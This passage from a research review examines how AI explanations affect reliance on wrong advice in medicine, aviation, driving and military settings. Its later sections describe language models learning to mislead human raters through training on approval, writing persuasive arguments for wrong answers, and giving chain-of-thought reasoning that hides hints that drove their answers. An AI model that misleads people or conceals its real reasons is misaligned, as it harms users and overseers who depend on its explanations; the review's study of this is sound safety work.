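In the study's detailed results, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were less deferential than those with one to three years, but people with five to 10 years or more than 20 years did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. These results only partly support Columbia DBMI's statement that resistance to wrong advice increased directly with clinical experience.

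### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some made a diagnosis first and then saw the advice, while others saw it from the start. The second group later reconsidered each case with the advice hidden, so everyone made two decisions.

Showing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public and by 19.0 points among physicians who read text explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that even physicians are vulnerable if they see the AI's answer before forming their own.

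Neither increase was statistically significant. With 153 physicians divided among eight combinations of explanation and order, each group had about 19 people, so a difference of 19 points is roughly four physicians. Final accuracy was also about the same in both orders. Early advice could plausibly fix a diagnosis in a physician's mind, which is one reason to ask people to decide first, but the experiment provides only weak evidence of this effect.

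### Three ways of explaining a diagnosis to radiologists

The most favourable result for explanations comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who tested 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short case description and one or two scans, and typed the diagnosis without a list to choose from. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

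- a standard answer, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short argument for or against each
- a chain of thought, with step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| | Standard answer | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Right diagnosis accepted | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
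| Wrong diagnosis accepted | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

When the AI gave a list of diagnoses, the table counts only the first as its answer. The ranges show separate results for cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists gave only one answer per case, so "accepted" means their diagnosis matched the AI's. Some would have chosen the same diagnosis without the AI's advice.

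One case shows how the forms could differ. A 59-year-old woman with uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the eye, had been blind in one eye for several years and had a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first and didn't include melanoma. The chain of thought included the reasoning that years of blindness suggested an old disease in the eye itself, such as a melanoma that had since spread. A radiologist could check that step against the case description.

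Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning like this helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's mistakes. This holds compared with the list, but not compared with the standard answer. Radiologists accepted 30% of wrong diagnoses with a chain of thought and between 25% and 31% with a standard answer. The chain of thought's apparent advantage over the standard answer came from cases where the AI was right.

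Some of that 7.2-point advantage over the standard-answer group came from the AI's greater accuracy. GPT-4 got one more answer right out of 20 when asked to reason step by step than when given the standard request. Radiologists accepted about nine in ten of its right answers, so the extra one could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 points (0.9 × 5).

Two ways of correcting for this gave different results. The chain of thought still did better than the other forms in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. But its advantage disappeared when the analysis included only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three forms or wrong in all three. That comparison is fairer, but it includes fewer cases and leaves out those where the forms differed most. The chain of thought may well have helped, but it is unclear how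 much of the benefit came from explaining the diagnosis and how much from improving it.

The ranked list had the opposite problem. Radiologists accepted most of its wrong first choices, even though doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the second was right. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, which discourages people from thinking of others. The list also gave reasons against its lower-ranked diagnoses, which may have led some radiologists to reject the right one.

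Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and the AI was wrong about different patients in each form. A few especially misleading cases could explain some of the difference in how often radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses.

### Why do the results differ?

| | Task | AI's accuracy | Accuracy without AI | Worst form when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues: doctors and students | Judge one suggested X-ray finding | 70% | Not measured | Text alone |
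| Xu and colleagues: public | Melanoma or harmless mole | 83% | About 70% | Text |
| Xu and colleagues: physicians | Name a skin disease | About 79% | 11.5% | No clear difference |
| Spitzer and colleagues: radiologists | Name a disease from scans and a case description | 65–80% | Lower than the AI's | Ranked list |

These results don't contradict each other, because each experiment compared text with something different. Kayser and colleagues found text worse than saliency maps, Xu and colleagues compared it with a prediction and a confidence score, and Spitzer and colleagues compared longer text with a short written answer. Text could be more misleading than a map even if a careful argument is no more misleading than a brief one.

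The radiologists could also check more of what they read. GPT-4's reasoning about the woman with uveal melanoma relied on her age, her blindness and other facts from the case description, and the radiologists knew what those facts implied. Participants in the X-ray experiment didn't have a radiologist's training. If they read that there was an opacity at the base of the lung, they had to find it on the image and decide what had caused it. Members of the public had to decide whether a slightly uneven mole counted as asymmetric. An explanation that cites an ambiguous feature is hard to disprove, especially for someone who has seen few examples.

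The question participants were asked may have affected the results. Kayser and colleagues asked whether the AI's finding was present, which focused everyone on that finding. On Koehler's account of how explaining a claim makes it more believable, this would make other possibilities harder to see. The radiologists and the physicians instead had to name a disease themselves, so they could reject the AI's answer more freely, but they also had to think of a better one to get the case right.

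The AI's accuracy probably doesn't explain the differences, since it was right in about 80% of cases both for the public, whose accuracy fell with text explanations when it was wrong, and for the radiologists who did well with a chain of thought. But the AI's accuracy does determine whether its advice helps on average. Advice with a text explanation raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong, so it would improve their average accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 61% of the time. The threshold for the prediction alone is almost the same, at 63%.

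### Does expertise protect people?

Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". In their view, a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and uses the explanation to check it, whereas a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. The idea is sensible, but they didn't test it directly, and the physicians in their study had the right diagnosis in mind in only about one case in nine.

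Other results suggest that expertise helps but isn't enough. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues had years of experience, yet accepted most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of a ranked list. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues did better than beginners when the AI was wrong, but still gave the wrong category more than half the time. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues followed meaningless labels for a disease none of them had seen before.

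Being able to judge the particular case without the AI seems to protect people from wrong advice. A dermatologist may be able to dismiss a bad explanation of a mole immediately but have no good way to judge an explanation of a brain scan. General medical experience is therefore a poor guide to who can safely use explained advice. Hospitals would learn more by measuring how often their staff get the same kind of case right without the AI.

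A fair test of expertise would give beginners and experts the same task and count how often each group abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. It would need enough cases that both groups could solve without the AI, since it counts only switches away from right answers.

### What other medical studies measured

Many medical studies of explanations couldn't have detected overreliance because they didn't look for it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped people judge cases of strep throat, but all the advice those people saw was correct. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who didn't specialize in reading X-rays, and the study's title attributes the benefit to correct advice. These studies show that explanations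 can reduce underreliance, which is valuable because a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis can also harm a patient.

Other studies focused on attitudes. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an AI more when it explained its answers in text and marked regions of the image. With these explanations, they were also more confident in their own diagnoses, which is an improvement only if those diagnoses are right.

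The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust but only six that measured safety. Explanations increased trust or otherwise had a positive effect in 24 of the 33. Of the six safety studies, two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 53 examined explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, features such as heat maps, similar cases and confidence scores made the AI easier to understand or improved diagnosis. In 22, some forms of explanation increased mental effort or led to overreliance. Some studies fall in both groups, so the same study could find that one kind of explanation helped and another did harm. The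 counts don't show how large the effects were.

### How realistic were the experiments?

The Kayser, Xu and Spitzer studies were all online simulations without real patients. The physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs alone. In a clinic, they could also examine the patient, ask how long the rash had been there and order tests. This extra information could expose a wrong explanation that looks convincing beside a single photograph.

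Other differences could make overreliance worse in practice. Participants had no queue of patients waiting, and they knew researchers were studying how they used AI. The AI was wrong in 17% to 35% of cases, which may have kept people more alert than a more accurate AI would.

The experiments also ended with the diagnosis, so they didn't measure what happened afterwards. If an AI wrongly diagnoses a doctor's patient with pneumonia, a colleague or a later test may catch the mistake. But someone at home who reads a convincing explanation of why their melanoma is harmless might never see a doctor.

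## What is known from aviation, driving, industrial control and the military?

Researchers know less about AI advice that comes with an explanation in these fields than in medicine. The main aviation and military experiments gave people wrong advice with little or no explanation, so they show how far a machine can mislead people but not whether explanations make the problem worse. The driving experiments varied the explanation, but most measured how people felt about the car rather than whether they stopped it from making a mistake. Air traffic controllers have tried displays of an AI's reasoning, but those trials had no comparison group. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives plant operators wrong diagnoses with and without explanations.

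### Pilots and a poor route

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which 30 airline pilots used planning software to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots had to sketch every route themselves, and the software calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the software suggested a route as soon as each problem appeared. The software gave no reasons for its routes other than the limits they met.

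On a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software suggested a poor route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. The route ran east between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. Of the ten pilots who automatically received the suggestion, four chose that route, compared with three in the group that could request a route and one in the group that could only sketch routes. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

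The pilots who received automatic suggestions didn't follow them blindly. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who could only sketch routes. Several drew a western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence near the end. They then returned to the eastern route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow label for such behaviour because it doesn't explain how the software influenced the pilots' thinking.

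Another flight suggests how the software had this effect. All 30 pilots went north around a storm, and 18 of the 20 who could get a suggestion took the software's route, which passed close to the forecast storm. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes went that close, and six stayed farther away. To draw each leg, they had to zoom in on the point where the route neared the storm, which led them to ask whether the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked only at the national map. Both routes were reasonable, but the pilots who sketched had noticed a risk that the others hadn't.

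The software also prevented mistakes. On a third flight, four of the ten pilots without suggestions went south into headwinds, a route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Of the 20 pilots with suggestions, 19 went north.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, studied pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. They report that a computer's early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives. Koehler described a similar effect in people who explain a claim, but the suggestion alone may have been enough to affect these pilots and dispatchers.

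### Following an aid against accurate gauges

People often don't check a machine, even when checking takes only a glance at a dial. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

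Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The aid still raised the average score from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100, because it helped with the other 88 events. Judging from the averages, students with the aid responded correctly to fewer than six of the 12 events where it failed, while students without it responded correctly to nearly all 12. Those 12 events should matter more than the total score to an airline that relies on its crew to catch the aid's failures.

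Excessive trust doesn't explain the errors. The students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was really 94% reliable.

In a second experiment, 144 students did the same tasks alone or in pairs. They made no fewer errors of either type when they worked in pairs, were told to verify everything, or saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. Students who were told about the two types of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. But the students weren't a trained crew, and the second member of each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work on.

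Skitka then told other students how reliable a computer and a set of gauges were, and asked what they would do if the two disagreed in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant. Overall, the students showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the flying task had followed wrong instructions because they didn't check the gauges, rather than because they saw the readings and dismissed them. The students' choices were hypothetical, but if the conclusion is right, an explanation could do harm just by making people think they don't need to check the gauges. It could also help by showing people which gauge to check.

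### Air traffic controllers and an agent's reasoning

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct aircraft through a simulated sector. The displays showed which other aircraft each agent had taken into account. Controllers noticed that Hawk treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots, at which closing a gap of one nautical mile would take five minutes. They could see from the display that Hawk was too cautious and why.

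This is encouraging for explanations that experts can check against what they know. But the controllers' task was to comment on the agents, not to manage traffic with them. Thinking aloud may also have made them study the displays more closely than usual, as it may have in the meal experiment. No group watched the agents without a display, so we don't know how many faults the controllers would have noticed anyway.

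### Do a car's explanations create too much trust?

A car's explanations can change people's opinion of its driving even when the driving stays the same. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, had 232 people experience simulated drives with explanations that were accurate or contained errors. Errors in the explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its driving ability. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes the same study, reports that people's average preference to rely on the car, on a ten-point scale, was 3.65 with accurate explanations, 2.43 with a low level of error and 1.60 with a high level.

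These passengers reacted to bad explanations much as some doctors did when an AI gave poor reasons for a correct X-ray finding. In both cases, the danger was underreliance. The driving study can't show whether a good explanation would make people accept bad driving, because the driving never varied. There was little sign of excessive trust, since people were not very willing to rely on the car even when its explanations were accurate.

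Vague explanations could be more dangerous than detailed ones because they can hide a car's mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A transparency paradox?* with 39 people who rode as passengers in a virtual-reality simulator. Some spoken explanations described nearby road users in enough detail to reveal when the car's software had misidentified one, such as by mistaking a van for a bus. Others were vague enough to conceal every such error.

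Passengers felt no safer with the vague explanations than with detailed ones that revealed a few errors. The researchers had expected the vague explanations to be reassuring, partly because of the earlier diet-app experiment with empty explanations. Passengers did become more anxious when detailed explanations exposed errors. They had no way to take control, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used what they learned.

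Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 people in a simulated car that steers and brakes itself but needs a driver to supervise it. The drivers could take over. Sometimes the car failed to detect a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and gave no warning.

One group had no extra display. The others saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line showing its planned path, or both. When the car failed, the box around the hazard could be missing, or the green line could run straight through the hazard.

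The boxes increased drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most. Greater awareness statistically accounted for better takeovers, so a designer who chose a display by asking drivers how much they trusted the car might choose the less useful one. The evidence is limited because only 12 drivers used each display, six by day and six by night.

The boxes also gave people a chance to catch errors of omission as well as wrong actions. A text explanation of advice usually can't reveal an omission, because a car that hasn't detected a pedestrian has no reason to brake and so nothing to explain. With a continuous display, the driver can still see that the pedestrian has no box.

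None of these experiments directly tested whether a convincing explanation delays drivers in taking over. To test this, researchers would need to give some drivers a plausible explanation just before the car makes a mistake, give others none, and compare how quickly the two groups take over.

### Explained faults in power plants

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system for operators of complex plants such as nuclear power stations. A diagnostic program compares plant data with physics-based models of the equipment, and a language model explains the diagnosis. The researchers argue that operators need to know why and how something has gone wrong to correct it, which is a stronger reason to explain a diagnosis than winning their trust.

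But if the program misdiagnosed a healthy pump as faulty, the language model might write a convincing explanation of a failure that hadn't happened, much as GPT-4V generated justifications for wrong diagnoses in the skin cancer experiment. To measure how often operators notice such errors, an experiment would need to include them.

### Military target identification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases, the system had wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile, and nobody overrode it in time. Operators can also wrongly reject a correct classification. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress,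 rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army academy, responded to advice about aircraft. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Neither group was given reasons for the advice.

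When the AI was wrong and the image contained enough detail to show the error, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores and experience with AI. The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, aren't rates of overreliance because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

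The researchers reported that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably exaggerates underreliance, because they counted advice as followed only if someone switched to it. The number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the count seems to include many people who had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch.

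Military training may have protected the cadets, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% when practising, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The public also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets weren't experienced officers, and no lives depended on their survey answers.

The cadets changed their answer more often when they read that the source had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6%). Information about testing made almost no difference to the public. Such information can help people decide how much to rely on a source, though it doesn't explain a particular answer.

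People who know a little about AI may be more prone to automation bias than people who know nothing about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, a sample that also supplied the later study's comparison group. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Spillner and colleagues, by contrast, found text explanations most persuasive for people with no experience of AI. The results may differ because only Spillner's experiment included reasons for the AI's advice, but the tasks and participants were also very different.

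No military experiment seems to have compared the same advice with and without an explanation. Such experiments are becoming more urgent as AI speeds up decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, a US system called Maven gave senior commanders information for targeting decisions within minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

### Why long explanations suit urgent decisions poorly

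Participants in the X-ray experiment could spend 40 seconds or more on an image, but the cadets had ten seconds at most, and a driver may have less. The person has to both understand the explanation and check it in that time.

People read about four words a second. If someone has T seconds to decide and needs c seconds to check the evidence, the explanation can contain at most

4 × (T − c) words

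If someone has ten seconds to decide and needs five to check, the explanation can be at most 20 words long. Even the short explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were typically longer than that, and the long ones would take 16 to 29 seconds to read.

The limit is even tighter in a car. In the simulator study by Wang and colleagues, the first clues to hidden hazards, such as a parked car or an advertising board, became visible 50 to 70 metres away. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 60 metres in just over four seconds. A driver could read about 17 words in that time, but would have to stop watching the road.

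Someone who reads a long explanation in an emergency may have no time left to check it, and can only judge whether it sounds right. An alarm makes this worse, because the operator has to act just as the text appears. Pilots and drivers also can't order another test or wait for a colleague, as a doctor often can. But they have evidence close at hand, on a gauge or through the windscreen, and a few words or a mark on a display are enough to direct them to it.

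Longer explanations may be more useful before or after an emergency. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) recommends giving air traffic controllers information when they are less busy and no aircraft are in conflict. In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (2025), the car took control from 46 people in a simulator, who then read text messages explaining why.

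Some decisions in these fields allow enough time to read a detailed explanation and check it. The pilots in the rerouting experiment had about 90 minutes for four flights, and an operator may have hours to investigate a slow leak. For such decisions, the medical experiments are probably a better guide to how people would respond than any experiment with a ten-second limit.

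## Why do language models write convincing explanations for wrong answers?

A language model writes whatever words are likely to come next, so once it has given an answer and added "because", it will usually give a reason for that answer, whether or not the answer is right. Developers also train the model to produce responses people approve of, and people approve of some wrong answers because they can't check them. The reasons in the text may differ from whatever led the model to its answer, so even a careful reader may not find the mistake.

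### Reasons for any answer

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested how convincingly language models could argue for wrong answers. They took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and, for each, picked a wrong option only slightly worse than the right one. Three models then argued for the wrong options. Raters scored how convincing each option was, from 1 to 5, before and after seeing the explanation.

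| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The table can't show which model was most persuasive, because the raters' scores for the same wrong options already differed by almost 0.8 points before they saw any explanation.

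Raters gave GPT-4's explanations an average of 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, even though every explanation supported a wrong answer. True statements can lead to a wrong conclusion if the explanation leaves out the facts that count against it. Checking each statement would not expose this kind of error, because the reader has to think of what is missing.

Ajwani and colleagues deliberately sought persuasive text, which a hospital would not do. But a medical system can produce very similar text by accident, as GPT-4V did when it explained another model's wrong diagnoses in the skin cancer experiment.

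*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such explanations change people's beliefs. The study collected 11,780 observations from 589 people, who rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the AI's verdict of true or false, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers called feedback deceptive if its verdict was wrong, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

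A wrong verdict alone made people believe false news headlines more and true ones less. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how far ratings could move in each direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. So the result doesn't prove that false reasons are more convincing than true ones.

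Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the reasons were true. People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. A doctor who asks whether the stated reasons support the diagnosis may catch some bad explanations, but to catch a valid argument from a false premise, the doctor has to check the premise against the patient.

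How well people resisted their first, intuitive answers on a test did not significantly change how much deceptive feedback affected them. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were more inclined to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations, although self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of real expertise. The explanations came from GPT-3, which was an old model by 2025, and the researchers kept only the more relevant and less repetitive ones.

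### What training on human approval rewards

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

This rewards accuracy only as far as raters can recognise it. Suppose a model is right in a share c of cases, and raters approve of a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

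c·a + (1 − c)·b

Training can raise raters' approval of a model's answers by making the model right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. In an invented example, the model is right half the time, and raters approve of 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points would raise overall approval by two points (0.10 × 0.20), while raising approval of wrong answers by ten points would raise it by five (0.50 × 0.10). If raters could spot most errors and approved of only 10% of wrong answers, the same gain in accuracy would raise overall approval by seven points.

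Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training leads models to write convincing explanations for wrong answers. They trained small models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a short computer program. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after the training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one built from judgements on that task and the other from general ratings of chatbots.

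| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judgements that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often overall, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely rose. With the task-specific reward, people were wrong 58.5% of the time about a question with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

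The people judging the answers had little time to check them against the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At four words a second, they could read 720 words in three minutes, about a fifth of a passage. For the rest, they had to rely on the model's argument. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more believable.

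The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. They usually wrote a few simple tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them all. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but people recognized only the earlier model's program as wrong. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. People spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) but made more mistakes.

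When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the models to mislead people.

### A serious objection to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and found that the models had been unable to learn the reading task properly. During training, the code cut the passages to less than a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. When they repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the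 question.

They then reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Part of the difference therefore came from the choice of model or other changes to the set-up.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. The length limit may have encouraged the dense programs that people found hard to read.

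Wen's team replied that they had left out the passages deliberately, since human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. But they didn't mention this in their paper, and those earlier judges had other help in checking the arguments. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary training has that effect.

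The table still records what people did, and it is a useful warning about training without access to the facts. A person who rates an AI's account of a scan without seeing the scan has much the same limitation as that reward model. They can reward a professional tone and a consistent argument, but not a correct reading of the image.

### Training for reasoning that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different reward in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions to school maths problems were right. They also trained a larger model to play two roles, a helpful one rewarded for right solutions that the verifier accepted and a sneaky one rewarded for wrong solutions that it accepted. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

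As model training progressed, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. Kirchner and colleagues also found that rewarding only right answers could make solutions harder for people to check, so a developer can't assume a more accurate model will be easier to supervise.

The method requires knowing the right answers during training, which is easy for school maths and much harder for a patient whose diagnosis is still disputed. It also does not prevent a persuasive model from being created, since the sneaky role produced one. Developers can use the method to train the helpful version, but users have to hope that the model stays helpful on problems unlike those in training.

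Other methods have models criticise an answer, debate it or write tests for it, so that people have more information to judge it by. Wen and colleagues argue that researchers have seldom tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real cause

A model can arrive at an answer for one reason and write down another. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes one way this can happen, in which the model in effect settles on the answer before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning only justifies that answer.

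An influential early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), tested GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude using example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and justified that choice without mentioning the pattern. In other trials, the cue was an answer suggested by the user. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks.

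Later tests follow the same logic. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note giving one of the options as the answer. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought. The disclosure rate is the share of influenced answers for which it does.

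In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length before they answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of the hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates for 12 reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 answers it influenced (69.7%). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

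DeepSeek R1 appears in both studies, with a rate of 39% in one and 74.8% in the other, so much of the gap between the studies must come from their tests. The figures therefore don't show that models became more open within a year. Scores also varied with the grading method within *Lie to Me*. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0% when Claude Sonnet judged its reasoning and 71.9% under a two-stage procedure, while other models scored higher under the two-stage one.

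### What the omission costs a user

Suppose a patient's referral letter suggests a blood clot in the lung, and an AI copies the suggestion but cites breathlessness and a fast heart rate as its reasons. The doctor checks the patient and finds both, but cannot tell from the explanation that the AI would have agreed with whatever the letter suggested.

If an AI copies its answer from a letter the doctor has also read, and its explanation leaves the letter out, the doctor may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the letter's suggestion has a 60% chance of being right, which is odds of 3 to 2. If the AI had reached its answer independently and was right in 80% of yes/no cases, its agreement would multiply the odds by four, raising the chance to about 86%. Because the AI only copied the letter, the chance is still 60%. A faithful explanation would mention the letter, so the doctor would know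 not to count the AI's agreement as evidence.

An explanation can also be faithful to the AI's reasoning and still be wrong. An AI might rule out a heart attack because the patient has no chest pain, and give that as its reason, even though some heart attacks cause no chest pain. A doctor who knows this can reject the advice, but the patient may find the same explanation reassuring. A faithful explanation reveals the mistake only to someone who already knows enough to recognise it.

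### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because researchers can't examine how a model explains a hint-driven answer if the hint no longer misleads it. The model's explanations of other answers may be no more faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

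They gave each of 18 models a short profile, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and asked for a yes/no answer with an explanation. Other models then predicted how the first would answer for a similar profile, with and without having read the explanation. If a model changes its diagnosis when only the patient's age changes, a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should have mentioned age. The score is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove:

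(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

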